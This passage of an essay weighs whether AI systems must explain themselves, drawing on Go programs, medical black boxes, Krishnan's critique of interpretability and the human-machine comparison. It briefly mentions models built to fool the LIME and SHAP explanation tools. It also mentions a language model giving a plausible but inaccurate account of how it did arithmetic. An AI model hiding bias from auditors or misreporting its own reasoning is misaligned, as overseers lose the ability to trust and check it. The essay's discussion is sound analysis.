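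Long access to a superhuman program may not be enough either. Players of the board game Go have had such programs since 2017, and a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues concluded that the programs had improved human play. But TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive Go player, thinks the study's own data suggest that the programs have had minimal impact on how well people play (*Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, 2025). Go programs recommend moves, whereas Schut and colleagues selected examples to teach one idea at a time, so the two cases are not directly comparable.

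### Treatments nobody could explain

If explanations often fail to improve decisions, the reason for requiring them is less clear. London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), considers the view that doctors should trust a system only if it can justify its advice by medical principles, which MYCIN could not do for its tetracycline rule.

London replies that doctors don't hold themselves to this standard. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding why it helps. Plausible theories have also led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. He argues that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, careful testing of a system's accuracy and reliability matters more than an explanation.

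The strength of the comparison with drugs depends on how the models are tested. A randomised trial of a drug compares similar patients with and without it, so it measures the drug's effect. The pneumonia models were not tested this way, so the tests could not reveal the danger to asthmatics. A trial in which some hospitals used the model and others did not might have revealed it, but patients might have died as a result. Researchers found the danger by reading a rule, sooner than such a trial would have revealed it.

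*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that a system they refuse to use benefits nobody. This is a good reason to offer explanations, but the experiments with birds show that people can value explanations that do not help them spot errors. Blackman (2025), reviewing the medical debate, finds the case against unexplained systems compelling for those that act on their own, but not for all medical AI.

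### Other ways to the same ends

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people rarely want interpretability for its own sake. They want to know whether a model is reliable or discriminatory, and they can often find this out more directly. An auditor who suspects racial discrimination can examine the training data and compare the model's decisions for different groups, without knowing how the model reaches them.

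Slack and colleagues built racially biased models to fool LIME and SHAP, but simply comparing the models' decisions by race would have exposed the bias at once, which supports her view.

Direct tests work less well for problems nobody has thought of. Specialists discovered the asthma pattern, and the stray question marks in Google DeepMind's data, by reading a model's rules or features. The experiments with lay users provide little evidence of how well this method works.

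A refused applicant also wants to learn what to change. Krishnan's argument applies here too, since the bank can find this out by rerunning the network. But Q would still not know whether the bank had a good reason for its requirements.

### One standard for people and machines

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues, 2019) asks whether people demand more of machines than of each other. A judge explains a sentence by citing facts, laws and aims, and is not expected to describe the brain activity behind the decision. The reasons people give can also be inaccurate, because people are often unaware of what influenced them. Zerilli and colleagues think that machines should generally give the same kind of reasons as people, and that requiring a full account of their inner workings is an unjustifiably high standard.

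Their argument is persuasive about the level of detail, since few borrowers would want a list of 286,000 neurons. It is less persuasive about how far to trust the reasons given. People can often judge a colleague's stated reasons because they have long experience of how people think. But a language model can give an equally familiar explanation, such as that it carried the one, when it actually added the two numbers in another way.

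Machines also differ from people in ways that can justify stricter requirements. A biased loan officer affects the applicants that officer sees, whereas a flaw in a bank's model can affect every applicant. The model is also easier to check, because the bank can submit Q's application a thousand times with small changes and record each result. It could not do this with a loan officer, who would remember the first application.
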